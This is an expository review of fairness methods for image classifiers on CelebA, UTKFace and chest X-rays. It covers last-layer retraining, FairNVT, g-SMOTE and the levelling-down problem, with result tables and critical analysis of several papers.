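Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tested an equalized odds penalty on chest X-rays in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*. They compared each network's AUC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with a disease above a random one without it, for men and women. The average gap in AUC on the training images was 0.002 with or without the penalty. On the test images, it was 0.087 with the penalty and 0.047 without, but that test set has only 234 X-rays, so the apparent harm may be noise. On about 45,000 validation X-rays, the gap was 0.007 either way, which suggests that the penalty had no effect.

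They also trained networks to recognise the people in CelebA, using a training rule that pushed women's faces further apart. The accuracy gap between the sexes fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new photos of people in the training set, but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points on people the network had never seen.

### Retraining one layer under a constraint

Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, propose applying the constraint to a very small part of the network. Their method has two steps:

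1. Train the whole network (a ResNet-18) in the ordinary way, with no attention to fairness.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, throw that layer away, and train a new one from scratch under a fairness constraint, on a set with equally many images from each subgroup.

The last layer only weights the features that the earlier layers extract, so it has far less capacity to memorise images than the full network. The method can work only if ordinary training produces features that describe hair as well as sex. To check this, Mao and colleagues cut the hair out of 29,300 CelebA training images and pasted it on a grey background. They retrained the last layer on 428 of these pictures, 107 per subgroup, and tested it on the rest. Worst-subgroup accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 26.8% for the original network on ordinary test images. The network had already been trained on the full photos,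 which may have made the test easier.

Sex is the sensitive attribute on both datasets. The CelebA task is to predict blond hair, using the official split. The UTKFace task is to predict whether someone is over 35, using a random split of 14,223 training images and 4,741 each for validation and testing. Each dataset also has a fourth, balanced set, with 1,569 images per subgroup on CelebA (6,276 in all) and 2,477 on UTKFace (9,908 in all).

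Mao and colleagues drew the balanced set from the training and validation images, and it does not overlap with the test set. In each dataset, it has as many images per subgroup as the rarest subgroup has in training and validation combined. That is 1,569 for blond men in CelebA (1,387 training and 182 validation) and 2,477 for women over 35 in UTKFace (1,858 and 619). The balanced set therefore contains every training and validation image of the rarest subgroup, and the network had already trained on 88% of those blond men and 75% of those older women.

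### The three constraints

Write p_i for the probability of "blond" that the network gives image i, y_i for the true label (1 or 0), and N_a for the number of images in sensitive group a. The equalized odds constraint adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

loss + α × ( |F(a) − F(b)| + |M(a) − M(b)| )

F(a) = (1/N_a) × Σ p_i × (1 − y_i), summed over group a

M(a) = (1/N_a) × Σ (1 − p_i) × y_i, summed over group a

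F is a proxy for false positives and M for missed positives, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The formula uses probabilities because error counts change in jumps, so gradient-based training can't optimize them directly.

M divides by the size of the whole group, whereas a true positive rate divides by the number of blond people in it. Only 2.0% of the men in CelebA's training images are blond, against 24.2% of the women. A classifier that missed 60% of blond men and 5% of blond women would therefore have an M of about 1.2% for both sexes and incur almost no penalty on that term, despite a 55-point difference in true positive rates. On a balanced set, half of each group is blond, so the penalty tracks the difference in true positive rates.

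The second constraint, accuracy equality, penalises the difference between the average losses of the two sensitive groups:

loss + α × |L(a) − L(b)|

The third, max-min fairness, replaces the loss with the highest of the four subgroup losses. This is the Group DRO objective, applied here to the last layer only.

### Results on each split

Mao and colleagues compared their method with four others. One trained the whole network under the constraint. The other three retrained the last layer, one on the uneven validation images without the constraint, one on the balanced images without the constraint, and one on the validation images with it. They averaged the results over twenty runs but reported no standard deviations.

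The next table covers the equalized odds constraint, where the gap is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. Each cell gives the training figure, then the test figure, in percent or points. For the last-layer methods, the training figures probably come from the images used to retrain the layer.

| | CelebA accuracy | CelebA gap | UTKFace accuracy | UTKFace gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
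| Whole network, constraint | 100 / 91.4 | 0.0 / 49.9 | 99.8 / 80.4 | 0.2 / 14.1 |
| Last layer, validation images | 91.8 / 91.3 | 30.8 / 32.7 | 82.1 / 79.3 | 12.6 / 15.2 |
| Last layer, balanced images | 91.3 / 90.8 | 10.0 / 20.7 | 86.4 / 79.7 | 6.9 / 10.4 |
| Last layer, validation images, constraint | 89.8 / 90.1 | 17.7 / 15.3 | 82.1 / 79.3 | 14.0 / 14.0 |
| Last layer, balanced images, constraint | 89.8 / 89.2 | 3.1 / 10.7 | 84.8 / 78.1 | 1.1 / 2.6 |

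The top row shows overfitting, with a perfect score on the training images but a 50-point gap on new ones. The full method cut the test gap to 10.7 points on CelebA and 2.6 on UTKFace, but its accuracy on each dataset was a little over two points lower than with constraints on the whole network.

Accuracy here is "weighted accuracy", for which Mao and colleagues give no formula. It is probably the average of the accuracies on blond and non-blond faces, since networks that fit CelebA's training images usually get about 95% on the natural test set, not 91%. These comparisons omit the plain baseline, which appears only in the hair experiment, with 94.6% average accuracy on the natural test set and 26.8% on the worst subgroup. Given the subgroup sizes, those figures imply an equalized odds gap of at least 35 points. The paper has no plain baseline for UTKFace.

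The other two constraints gave similar results. In this table, "fairness" means the accuracy gap between the sexes in the first five rows (lower is better) and worst-subgroup accuracy in the last five (higher is better).

| | CelebA accuracy | CelebA fairness | UTKFace accuracy | UTKFace fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy equality** | | | | |
| Whole network, constraint | 100 / 91.4 | 0.0 / 4.9 | 99.8 / 80.5 | 0.1 / 3.7 |
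| Last layer, validation images | 91.8 / 91.3 | 6.6 / 4.3 | 82.1 / 79.3 | 2.7 / 2.9 |
| Last layer, balanced images | 91.3 / 90.8 | 2.6 / 2.0 | 86.4 / 79.7 | 1.2 / 2.6 |
| Last layer, validation images, constraint | 90.7 / 90.4 | 1.6 / 0.9 | 82.2 / 79.1 | 1.0 / 2.8 |
| Last layer, balanced images, constraint | 89.8 / 90.0 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 85.7 / 78.5 | 0.3 / 1.1 |
| **Max-min fairness** | | | | |
| Whole network, constraint | 100 / 91.0 | 100 / 39.3 | 99.9 / 81.4 | 99.7 / 71.0 |
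| Last layer, validation images | 91.8 / 91.3 | 63.3 / 59.8 | 82.1 / 79.3 | 73.6 / 68.9 |
| Last layer, balanced images | 91.3 / 90.8 | 87.2 / 73.2 | 86.4 / 79.7 | 82.5 / 72.7 |
| Last layer, validation images, constraint | 89.6 / 88.8 | 87.9 / 71.7 | 80.7 / 77.9 | 77.6 / 72.6 |
| Last layer, balanced images, constraint | 90.2 / 89.8 | 86.8 / 80.3 | 85.1 / 78.8 | 82.9 / 74.5 |

Worst-subgroup accuracy on CelebA rose from 39.3% to 80.3%, so the method helped blond men and did not just narrow the gap by lowering accuracy for everyone else. On UTKFace, worst-subgroup accuracy rose by only 3.5 points while weighted accuracy fell by 2.6 points, a much worse trade-off.

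### How much comes from the balanced data

Comparing the four last-layer methods roughly separates the effect of balanced data from that of the constraint. On CelebA, retraining on uneven data without the constraint left an equalized odds gap of 32.7 points. Balanced data alone reduced the gap by 12.0 points, the constraint alone by 17.4, and both together by 22.0. On UTKFace, the starting gap was 15.2 points. Balanced data alone reduced it by 4.8 points and the constraint alone by only 1.2, but both together reduced it by 12.6. The constraint had little effect on UTKFace without balanced data, perhaps because of the denominators in the penalty.

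The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing, because Mao and colleagues tuned α separately for each method. On CelebA, it was 10 for the validation images and 2 for the balanced set. The balanced set also has a different number of images, and the model had already seen most of them, unlike the validation images. Mao and colleagues kept the settings that gave the best sum of accuracy and fairness. They say they tuned on a separate validation set, but the balanced set already included every blond man in CelebA's validation split.

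Retraining on images the frozen layers had already trained on probably hurt the method. With balanced data and no constraint, the CelebA gap doubled from 10.0 points on the retraining images to 20.7 on the test images. Mao and colleagues also ran a version whose frozen layers were trained on ImageNet instead of CelebA. There, the gap rose only from 7.0 to 11.4, and adding the constraint reduced the test gap to 6.2. But the ImageNet features were worse, and accuracy with the constraint was 84.1% instead of 89.2%. On UTKFace it fell to 68.2%.

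### Deep feature reweighting

Mao and colleagues built on deep feature reweighting, a simpler method with no fairness constraint. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) describe it in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, then fit a new last layer to balanced images that the network has not seen. For CelebA, they use 728 images from the validation split, made up of all 182 blond men and 182 images from each of the other three subgroups. The new layer is a logistic regression, which computes a probability from a weighted sum of 2,048 features, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. They repeat the fit ten times with different random images from the larger subgroups and average the weights.

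They also tried reusing training images in the second step, which shows how much fresh images matter.

| Images used to retrain the last layer | Worst-subgroup accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Balanced training images, all seen before | 80.7% | 90.6% |
| Balanced validation images | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Balanced training images, with blond men left out of the first step | 89.0% | 91.6% |

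The network in the last row learned its features from data with no blond men, and still did better than one trained on all 1,387. Their explanation is that a network's features for images it has trained on differ from its features for new images of the same kind, so a last layer fitted to the training images faces a different distribution at test time. The network had already trained on most of the blond men in Mao and colleagues' balanced set, and their own balanced-only variant reached only 73.2%, though with a smaller network.

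Deep feature reweighting lost about four points of average accuracy, though another table in the same paper gives its average as 89.6%, which would make the loss nearly six points. Group DRO lost only two points in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, with about the same worst-subgroup accuracy. Deep feature reweighting raised worst-subgroup accuracy by 41 points over a weak baseline, but the gain is about nine points over the better-tuned baseline of Idrissi and colleagues. A later section covers a 2026 re-test by Tan and colleagues.

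Worst-subgroup accuracy depends heavily on small details of the second step. Cutting every subgroup to the same size gave 88.3%, but keeping all the validation images and drawing from the subgroups equally often gave 67.7%. A single fit reached about 85%, while the average of three fits reached 88.6%. The first step matters much less. Over four combinations of training settings, the baseline's worst-subgroup accuracy ranged from 40.6% to 46.9%, and retraining raised it to between 85.6% and 88.3%. This is an advantage over Group DRO, which needs careful tuning of the whole network.

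### Is the last layer the right one?

Kirichenko and colleagues found that worst-subgroup accuracy on CelebA fell as they retrained more of the network from scratch on the balanced validation images. It was 88.3% when they retrained only the last layer, 83.0% for the last block of layers and 77.8% for the whole network. The larger parts presumably overfit because there were so few images.

Mao and colleagues, however, got better results from an early block than from the last layer when they updated one block at a time under their constraints, starting from the trained weights. Updating the early block, just after the input layer, gave an equalized odds gap of 7.1 points and 90.3% accuracy, compared with 10.9 points and 86.3% for the last layer. With the max-min constraint, worst-subgroup accuracy was 86.0% for that block and 78.1% for the last layer. Their main table lists the same last-layer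 method at 89.2% accuracy, about three points higher, so part of the early block's advantage may come from a difference in setup. Still, these results fit poorly with the idea that the method works because the last layer is too small to overfit. Careful fine-tuning on balanced data seems to work in several parts of the network.

Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard useful attributes before the last layer. They fit the new classifier to selected features from all layers and report significant gains in worst-subgroup accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

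### FairNVT: a frozen transformer and added noise

*FairNVT* freezes all the pretrained weights of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It trains only small add-on modules (adapters) and the final classifiers, which together have about 6% as many weights as the transformer. One adapter learns the target, such as smiling, and another learns the sensitive attribute, such as sex. Each produces a list of numbers for the image. The method scales down the sensitive list if its overall magnitude exceeds a limit, adds random noise to it, and joins it to the target list before the final classification. One additional loss pushes the two lists apart, and another penalises the demographic parity gap.

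The CelebA experiments use the official split. The UTKFace experiments use the dataset's three parts as training, validation and test sets. Results are averaged over three runs, using the settings with the highest validation accuracy. The gap is the averaged equalized odds gap.

| Task, sensitive attribute | Baseline accuracy | Baseline gap | FairNVT accuracy | FairNVT gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
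| CelebA: smiling, sex | 89.6% | 5.2 | 93.1% | 2.5 |
| CelebA: big nose, age | 81.2% | 22.0 | 83.4% | 11.1 |
| CelebA: wavy hair, sex | 84.4% | 27.6 | 87.8% | 17.1 |
| CelebA: big nose, sex | 81.6% | 36.8 | 81.2% | 8.3 |
| UTKFace: gender, age | 97.3% | 3.1 | 97.7% | 0.9 |

Debiasing appears to improve accuracy on four of the five tasks, but an ablation on smiling suggests that the gain has another cause. With the parity penalty, the separating loss and the noise all switched off, accuracy was 93.1% and the equalized odds gap was 3.8 points. The baseline in the table has only one adapter, so the extra accuracy seems to come from the larger design or its tuning. Compared with the ablated model, debiasing did not reduce accuracy and narrowed the equalized odds gap by 1.3 points, less than the standard deviation of 1.5 between runs. The demographic parity gap fell more clearly, from 14.1 to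 9.1 points. Enforcing parity more strongly reduced it to 5.7, but the equalized odds gap rose to 6.1 and accuracy fell to 92.1%.

The noise does little to make predictions fairer, since removing it changed the parity gap only from 9.1 to 9.3 points. Its purpose is to hide a person's sex from anyone who obtains the features, and a second network trained to guess sex from the joined list was right only 52.1% of the time. But the joined list contains the target list unchanged, and a network that saw only the target list was right 68.3% of the time. The noise makes the information harder to learn but doesn't remove it. When the noise was averaged over 50 draws, accuracy rose to 92.5%.

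### The cost in group labels

Like Group DRO, FairNVT needs the sensitive attribute of every training image, which on CelebA means 162,770 labels.

Retraining the last layer takes far fewer labels. If hair colour is already known, finding every blond man in CelebA's validation split means labelling the sex of its 3,056 blond faces. Filling the other subgroups means labelling a few hundred non-blond faces as well, so deep feature reweighting could run on roughly 3,500 labels. Mao and colleagues' balanced set also needs every blond man from the training split, which raises the total to about 30,000. Most of the extra labels are for images the network has already trained on, and Kirichenko and colleagues got worse results with such images.

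Kirichenko and colleagues recommend collecting a balanced validation set and using it both to choose settings and to retrain the last layer. Most rival methods already need group labels for choosing settings, so retraining requires no extra labels. The difficulty is finding enough members of the rarest subgroup.

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) explores balancing the retraining images by class alone (blond and not blond), a step that needs no sex labels. Whether the images were already used in training probably matters here too. When Kirichenko and colleagues balanced by hair colour alone and reused the training images, worst-subgroup accuracy on CelebA was only 52.9%.

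## When fairness improves because every group does worse

Retraining the last layer on balanced images made networks more accurate on blond men, but a fairness gap can also narrow without any group becoming more accurate. Zietlow and colleagues checked for this by reporting accuracy separately for men and women. On CelebA, nearly every existing debiasing method they tested lowered accuracy for both sexes, including the methods that narrowed the standard gaps most.

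### Pareto inefficiency

An outcome is Pareto inefficient if another available outcome would be better for at least one group and worse for none. Suppose a test set has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and a developer can choose among four classifiers.

| Classifier | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | Accuracy gap | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 94% | 88% | 6 points | 91% |
| Rebalanced | 92% | 90% | 2 points | 91% |
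| Levelled down | 90% | 88% | 2 points | 89% |
| Worse for everyone | 88% | 86% | 2 points | 87% |

The rebalanced classifier trades accuracy on women for accuracy on men, making 20 more mistakes on women than the baseline and 20 fewer on men. The levelled-down classifier makes 40 more mistakes on women and no fewer on men. The last classifier makes 60 more mistakes on women and 20 more on men. The levelled-down and last classifiers are both Pareto inefficient, because the baseline is more accurate than each of them for at least one sex and less accurate for neither.

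All three debiased classifiers have the same 2-point gap. If a paper reported only that overall accuracy fell from 91% to 87% while the gap fell from 6 points to 2, most readers would assume the accuracy was lost in order to help men, when accuracy for men fell too. Zietlow and colleagues complain that most papers on fairness methods report only overall accuracy and the gap.

### Seven methods on thirteen attributes

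The results are averages over thirteen CelebA attributes, such as smiling, eyeglasses and black hair, whose labels earlier researchers had judged equally good for men and women. Each method has its own baseline. Four of the methods used Wang and colleagues' code, in which one network predicts many attributes at once, and two used a separate ResNet-50 for each attribute. Fair Mixup, which trains on blends of images from the two groups, used a smaller network and larger images.

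In the table, the "stronger" sex for a given attribute is the one that scores higher on that measure, and the "weaker" sex is the other. The last column is the equal opportunity gap.

| Method | Accuracy, stronger sex | Accuracy, weaker sex | True positive rate, stronger | True positive rate, weaker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline, one shared network** | 93.66 | 89.52 | 72.29 | 57.09 | 15.20 |
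| Oversampling rare subgroups | 93.35 | 89.06 | 67.41 | 59.74 | 7.67 |
| Domain-discriminative (predicts the subgroup) | 93.69 | 89.39 | 70.13 | 55.06 | 15.08 |
| Domain-independent (one head per sex) | 93.04 | 88.93 | 75.61 | 66.05 | 9.56 |
| Adversarial training | 93.15 | 88.08 | 59.59 | 40.72 | 18.87 |
| **Baseline, one network per attribute** | 94.46 | 90.14 | 73.88 | 61.34 | 12.54 |
| GAN-generated faces | 94.03 | 89.85 | 70.36 | 61.25 | 9.11 |
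| Fairness penalty | 94.42 | 87.86 | 56.11 | 52.34 | 3.77 |
| **Baseline for Fair Mixup** | 93.85 | 91.44 | 80.89 | 72.92 | 7.97 |
| Fair Mixup | 90.42 | 86.36 | 47.85 | 44.27 | 3.58 |

Every method lowered accuracy for the sex with lower accuracy, and all but one lowered it for the other sex too. The exception raised it by a negligible 0.03 points. Fair Mixup, the most extreme case, more than halved the gap between the sexes, but it identified fewer than half of the people who had an attribute, while its baseline identified more than 70% of them for each sex.

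The fairness penalty is the clearest example of how a gap can mislead. It adds this term to the ordinary loss:

λ × (average score of women who have the attribute − average score of men who have it)²

A fairness penalty cut the equal opportunity gap from 12.5 to 3.8 points, but true positive rates fell by 18 points for the sex that started with the higher rate and by 9 for the other. When Zietlow and colleagues varied λ, which controls the penalty's strength, accuracy for the worst-performing sensitive group fell as the gap narrowed.

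According to their abstract, the best-performing groups lose the most. That fits the true positive rates under the penalty, but not the accuracies. With five of the seven methods, the lower-performing sex lost more accuracy than the other. Under the penalty, the accuracy gap between the sexes widened from 4.3 to 6.6 points, while the equal opportunity gap shrank. Adversarial training widened the equal opportunity gap and made both sexes worse off.

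Domain-independent training is harder to call a failure. It lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points for both sexes, so it is Pareto inefficient on accuracy. But it raised the true positive rate by 3 points for the sex that was classified better and 9 points for the other. It evidently labels more faces positive, which finds more people with grey hair or a hat but also produces more false positives. Most faces lack such attributes, so false positives weigh heavily in accuracy on a natural test set. Zietlow and colleagues prefer accuracy to the true positive rate because a classifier that labels everyone positive has a perfect true positive rate. That is a good reason not to rely on the true positive rate alone, but it doesn't make a 0.6-point loss of accuracy outweigh a 9-point gain in the true positive rate. The invented hair-colour classifier in the first section had the same pattern.

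The smaller differences in the table may also be unreliable. Zietlow and colleagues measured each network about 94 times during training and reported the checkpoint with the highest worst sensitive-group accuracy, using the same images to choose the checkpoint and to score it. The table has no error bars, and this selection inflates every row, though not necessarily by the same amount. It might explain the 0.3-point loss from GAN-generated faces, but the losses from the penalty, adversarial training and Fair Mixup are too large for it to explain.

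### Bias, variance and noise

Zietlow and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting a classifier's errors into three parts. Imagine training many networks, each on a different random sample of faces, and showing all of them a new photo x. Write y*(x) for the best possible answer and m(x) for the answer that most of the networks give. For a yes/no attribute:

- noise N(x) is the share of labels for x that disagree with y*(x);
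- bias B(x) is 1 if m(x) differs from y*(x), and 0 otherwise;
- variance V(x) is the share of networks that disagree with m(x).

The expected error on x is then

c₁(x) × N(x) + B(x) + c₂(x) × V(x)

where c₁ and c₂ are factors that depend on the photo. When the majority is right, c₂ is 1. When the majority is wrong it is −1, because a network that disagrees with a wrong majority is right. If 70 of 100 networks correctly label a man blond, the bias is 0, the variance is 0.3 and the expected error is 30%. If only 30 of them do, the bias is 1, the variance is again 0.3 and the expected error is 1 − 0.3, or 70%.

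Averaging each term over the photos of women (a) and of men (b), with the factors folded in, gives the expected fairness gap:

|(N_a + B_a + V_a) − (N_b + B_b + V_b)|

When a model has few parameters, variance is small compared with noise (N) and bias (B), so the error gap between groups a and b is roughly |N_a + B_a − N_b − B_b|. Training error directly estimates noise plus bias, so a developer can equalize two groups' training errors and expect the result to carry over to new people. This holds for much of the early work on fairness, which used simple models on tables of personal data.

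Deep networks are different because they can fit almost anything. They can reach zero training error even on images with random labels. Zietlow and colleagues therefore take bias to be close to zero. They set noise to exactly zero for a different reason, which is that CelebA and most other image datasets record one label per image, so there is no disagreement to measure. What remains is

|V_a − V_b|

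This is generalisation error, the extra mistakes a network makes on new images compared with its training images. A penalty computed on the training images can't reduce it, which fits what Cherepanova and colleagues found on chest X-rays.

Zietlow and colleagues argue that such methods narrow gaps because anything that damages a network tends to do so, since a random classifier has no gaps. They suggest that penalties may inject noise into training, that artificial faces may be poor training data, and that stopping early may have the same effect. They did not test which of these happened in which method.

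The argument has limits, some of which they state. It covers only fairness measures that a perfect classifier would satisfy, so it does not apply to demographic parity. It also assumes that training has driven errors close to zero and that each photo has a single label. If a dataset kept several conflicting labels for each photo, noise would no longer vanish, and a method might improve fairness without using held-out images.

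Zero training error is weaker evidence of zero bias than it seems. If noise and bias were both zero, the networks' majority answer would be right for every photo. At most half of the networks could then be wrong about any photo, so expected accuracy could not fall below 50% for any subgroup. Yet Sagawa and colleagues' baseline, which had memorised its training images, correctly classified fewer than half of the blond men in the test set. Networks trained on CelebA's natural mix seem to share a systematic error about blond men, which by this definition is bias. The practical conclusion still holds, because errors that are absent in training must have arisen in generalising, whether they are called bias or variance. But reducing variance may not be enough to fix them.

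### g-SMOTE

If the gap comes from poor generalisation, the remedy is more varied training data. Zietlow and colleagues generated such data with a GAN, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic picture. Their GAN was invertible, so it could also turn a real photo into a code. Similar faces have nearby codes, and a code between two others usually gives a plausible face with features of both.

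An older technique, SMOTE, makes artificial data points for a rare class by picking a point on the line between an example and one of its neighbours. The new version, g-SMOTE, works on latent codes and blends more than two faces:

1. Take a training photo and find the codes nearest to its own among photos with the same target label.
2. Pick k of those neighbours at random. Three worked best.
3. Choose a random point in the solid whose corners are the photo and its neighbours. With three neighbours, this is a four-cornered pyramid.
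4. Turn that point into a picture and give it the shared label.

The method assumes that the label is the same everywhere inside the solid, for example that a blend of four people wearing glasses also wears glasses.

An adaptive version blends faces from whichever group has the lowest accuracy on held-out images. After each training step, it generates a batch of faces from that group and adds them to an extended training set. A setting fixes how often the network trains on the original photos instead, to keep artificial faces from dominating the training. Group DRO also prioritises the worst group, but identifies it by training loss.

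Over the thirteen attributes, plain g-SMOTE raised accuracy from 90.14% to 90.35% for the sex with lower accuracy and from 94.46% to 94.59% for the sex with higher accuracy. Adaptive g-SMOTE produced about the same gain for the lower-accuracy sex and left the other unchanged. No other method in the comparison improved accuracy for the lower-accuracy sex. The gains are small but fairly consistent. Over 32 attributes, with three training runs each, adaptive g-SMOTE raised worst sensitive-group accuracy on 28, matched the baseline on two and lowered it on two. The largest gain was 0.9 points, on wavy hair.

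g-SMOTE worsened fairness by the usual measures. The plain version widened the equal opportunity gap from 12.5 to 15.1 percentage points and reduced the lower of the two sexes' true positive rates from 61.3% to 58.3%. Zietlow and colleagues acknowledge the fall in true positive rates. Domain-independent training gained true positives but lost accuracy, and anyone who rejects it for that trade-off has to accept g-SMOTE, which did the reverse. The choice depends on which kind of mistake matters in the application.

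RandAugment, a much simpler method that applies standard random distortions to images, also helped the sex with lower accuracy more than g-SMOTE did. On its own, it raised worst sensitive-group accuracy from 89.15% to 90.17%, compared with 89.63% for g-SMOTE alone and 90.33% for both together. The GAN adds some benefit, but most of the gain comes from RandAugment, which takes a few lines of code and needs no group labels.

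The 32-attribute experiment used only 10,000 training images, about a sixteenth of the training split. The main comparison of g-SMOTE with its baseline probably did too, because the two experiments' scores are nearly identical. Averaged over the thirteen attributes, the score for the sex on which the classifier does worse is 90.16% for the baseline and 90.35% for the adaptive method in the 10,000-image experiment, and 90.14% and 90.36% in the main comparison.

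### Four subgroups instead of two sexes

Zietlow and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the four subgroups of each attribute instead of the two sexes. They kept the 32 attributes for which every subgroup contains at least 0.3% of the images.

| | Average accuracy | Worst-subgroup accuracy | Equalized odds gap, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000 training images** | | | |
| Baseline | 85.65% | 62.16% | 28.22 |
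| g-SMOTE | 85.16% | 63.54% | 27.75 |
| Adaptive g-SMOTE | 84.91% | 64.36% | 19.82 |
| **160,000 training images** | | | |
| Baseline | 87.37% | 61.74% | 30.89 |
| g-SMOTE | 87.27% | 61.84% | 31.24 |
| Adaptive g-SMOTE | 85.77% | 68.06% | 19.29 |

On the full training set, adaptive g-SMOTE raised worst-subgroup accuracy by 6.3 points and cut the equalized odds gap by more than a third, but lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points. On a test set of about 20,000 images, that drop in average accuracy means roughly 320 more mistakes for each attribute. A trade-off therefore remains between subgroups even where it disappears between the sexes. Men and women can both gain from better generalisation, but raising accuracy on the rarest subgroup means losing some of the accuracy the network gains by using that subgroup's rarity in its predictions.

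With the full training set, plain g-SMOTE had almost no effect, improving the worst subgroup by 0.1 points. Nearly all of the improvement came from choosing whom to generate, although that choice had made little difference for men and women.

The baseline trained on sixteen times as many real photos had an average accuracy 1.7 points higher than the other baseline, but its worst-subgroup accuracy was slightly lower, at 61.7% compared with 62.2%. Having many more examples of each subgroup should have reduced variance, so this result fits the suspicion that the errors on rare subgroups are largely systematic. It also supports Zietlow and colleagues' recommendation to gather more data specifically for the worst-served group, since more data in the old proportions doesn't seem to help that group.

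### The case against levelling down, and an egalitarian reply

Philosophers argued about levelling down long before anyone measured it in a classifier. Derek Parfit named the levelling down objection, according to Temkin's *Egalitarianism Defended* (2003). *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes it as the objection that reducing inequality is not desirable if it means pulling the better-off group down to the level of the worse-off.

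The objection has particular force against fairness measures because researchers adopted them to help people whom a system serves badly. If a classifier misses more tumours in women than in men, a woman's complaint is that it may miss hers. Missing more tumours in men doesn't help her, and missing more in everyone leaves her worse off. A hospital that knowingly gave all its patients a worse tool to make its statistics match would also harm them by showing them little concern. On this view, the proper aim is to raise accuracy for the worst-served group, and a narrower gap counts as progress only if it results from that.

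This can happen outside the laboratory. Under a legal settlement, Meta adopted a system to even out who sees ads for opportunities such as housing and jobs. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the disparities measured under the settlement but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. The settlement's metrics did not prevent this drop in reach.

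A rule can block levelling down by setting a minimum for each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* combines such minimums with a concern for equality, so that no one can reach equality by lowering the better-off group below its minimum. Tan and colleagues use a similar no-harm condition, which limits each group's error to its baseline.

Temkin, an egalitarian, replies that it is bad, because unfair, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. On this view, equality has value in itself, so levelling down makes an outcome better in one respect. Temkin doesn't have to recommend levelling down, because on this account any reasonable egalitarian also cares about other things, such as how well off people are, and these can easily outweigh the gain in equality. The objection carries more weight for people who think that nothing can be better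 in any respect unless it is better for someone, a principle Temkin rejects.

Temkin separates this view from deontic egalitarianism, which holds that there is a duty to promote equality whether or not the outcome is better. A defender of equal error rates could appeal to such a duty, because a public authority may owe men and women the same standard of service even if providing it benefits no one. There can also be practical reasons to want equality. If a police face-matching system made as many mistakes about powerful people as about everyone else, someone would probably fix it sooner.

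None of this gives much support to the classifiers in Zietlow and colleagues' table. Temkin is concerned with how people's lives compare, and a narrower gap in detecting smiles changes that only if someone's prospects depend on smile detection. The reply also requires a settled view of which inequality counts, but the fairness penalty narrowed one gap between the sexes and widened another. O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that we can't answer questions about the scope of equality without first working out the different ways in which unequal distributions can be bad. For a face classifier, that means knowing what it is for and whom its mistakes harm, which we can't learn from a benchmark on hair and eyeglasses.

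### Checking two later papers for group accuracy

Readers can only spot levelling down if a paper reports accuracy for each group. *Component-Based Fairness in Face Attribute Classification with Bayesian Network-informed Meta Learning* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) does not report this. Its method, BNMR, aims to make a classifier fair across facial features, such as big lips or a double chin, by learning how heavily to weight each training image. At every step, BNMR makes a trial update to the classifier, checks the gap in true positive rates on a small sample of validation images for each feature, and shifts the image weights to reduce that gap before making the real update. Because facial features tend to occur together, it corrects the estimates with a Bayesian network, which maps these dependencies and their probabilities.

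The gap between men and women fell from 29.9 to 22.0 points for attractiveness and from 3.6 to 1.7 for smiling. Overall accuracy on attractiveness stayed at 80.13%, so men and women can't both have lost accuracy. The gap could still have narrowed because the classifier recognised fewer of the women labelled attractive, while fewer false positives kept overall accuracy the same. On smiling, accuracy fell from 92.29% to 92.10%, so both sexes may have lost a little.

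The main results table also probably has two columns swapped. It gives each gap both as a difference between two true positive rates and as a relative difference, which divides that difference by one of the rates and so can never be smaller. But for smiling across five features, BNMR's difference is 3.88 and its relative difference is 2.50. Another table lists the same numbers under the opposite headings.

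*FineFACE* (Manzoor and Rattani, 2024) reports accuracy for each sex. The method adds classifiers at three depths of a ResNet-50, because early layers pick up edges and texture that later layers lose. Each classifier marks the part of the face it relied on, and the others train on that crop. The final prediction averages eight scores. Training needs no sex labels.

| Mean over 13 CelebA attributes | Baseline | FineFACE |
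|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, stronger sex | 94.46% | 92.94% |
| Accuracy, weaker sex | 90.14% | 92.76% |
| True positive rate, stronger sex | 73.88% | 76.97% |
| True positive rate, weaker sex | 61.34% | 75.79% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 12.54 | 1.18 |

On these figures, the sex with the lower score gained 2.6 points and the other lost 1.5, so the method rebalanced performance without improving it for everyone, like the second classifier in the invented example. Manzoor and Rattani call the result Pareto-efficient, which is defensible in the sense that no other method in their table beats it for both sexes.

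The comparison is weak. The baseline column is identical to Zietlow and colleagues' to the second decimal, and their networks were trained on images of 128 by 128 pixels, probably only 10,000 of them. FineFACE used images of 448 by 448, about twelve times as many pixels, which is a large advantage for a method that relies on fine detail. The near-equal accuracy for men and women is also surprising. The gap averages 0.18 points, but if true accuracy were the same for both sexes on all thirteen attributes, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.27 on CelebA's official test split.

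FineFACE's results on UTKFace are more persuasive because they cover every subgroup and include a plain ResNet-50 trained on the same data. Manzoor and Rattani trained both networks to predict gender on FairFace, a collection of 108,000 faces from seven ethnic groups, and then tested them on UTKFace. Overall accuracy was 81.9% for the ResNet-50 and 88.5% for FineFACE. Of the ten subgroups formed by gender and ethnicity, FineFACE was more accurate on eight, equally accurate on one, and 0.7 points less accurate on Black men. Its accuracy on Black women was 12.1 points higher, at 79.7%, but this was still the lowest of any subgroup and 14 points below the figure for Black men.

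## Estimating the best possible trade-off on CelebA

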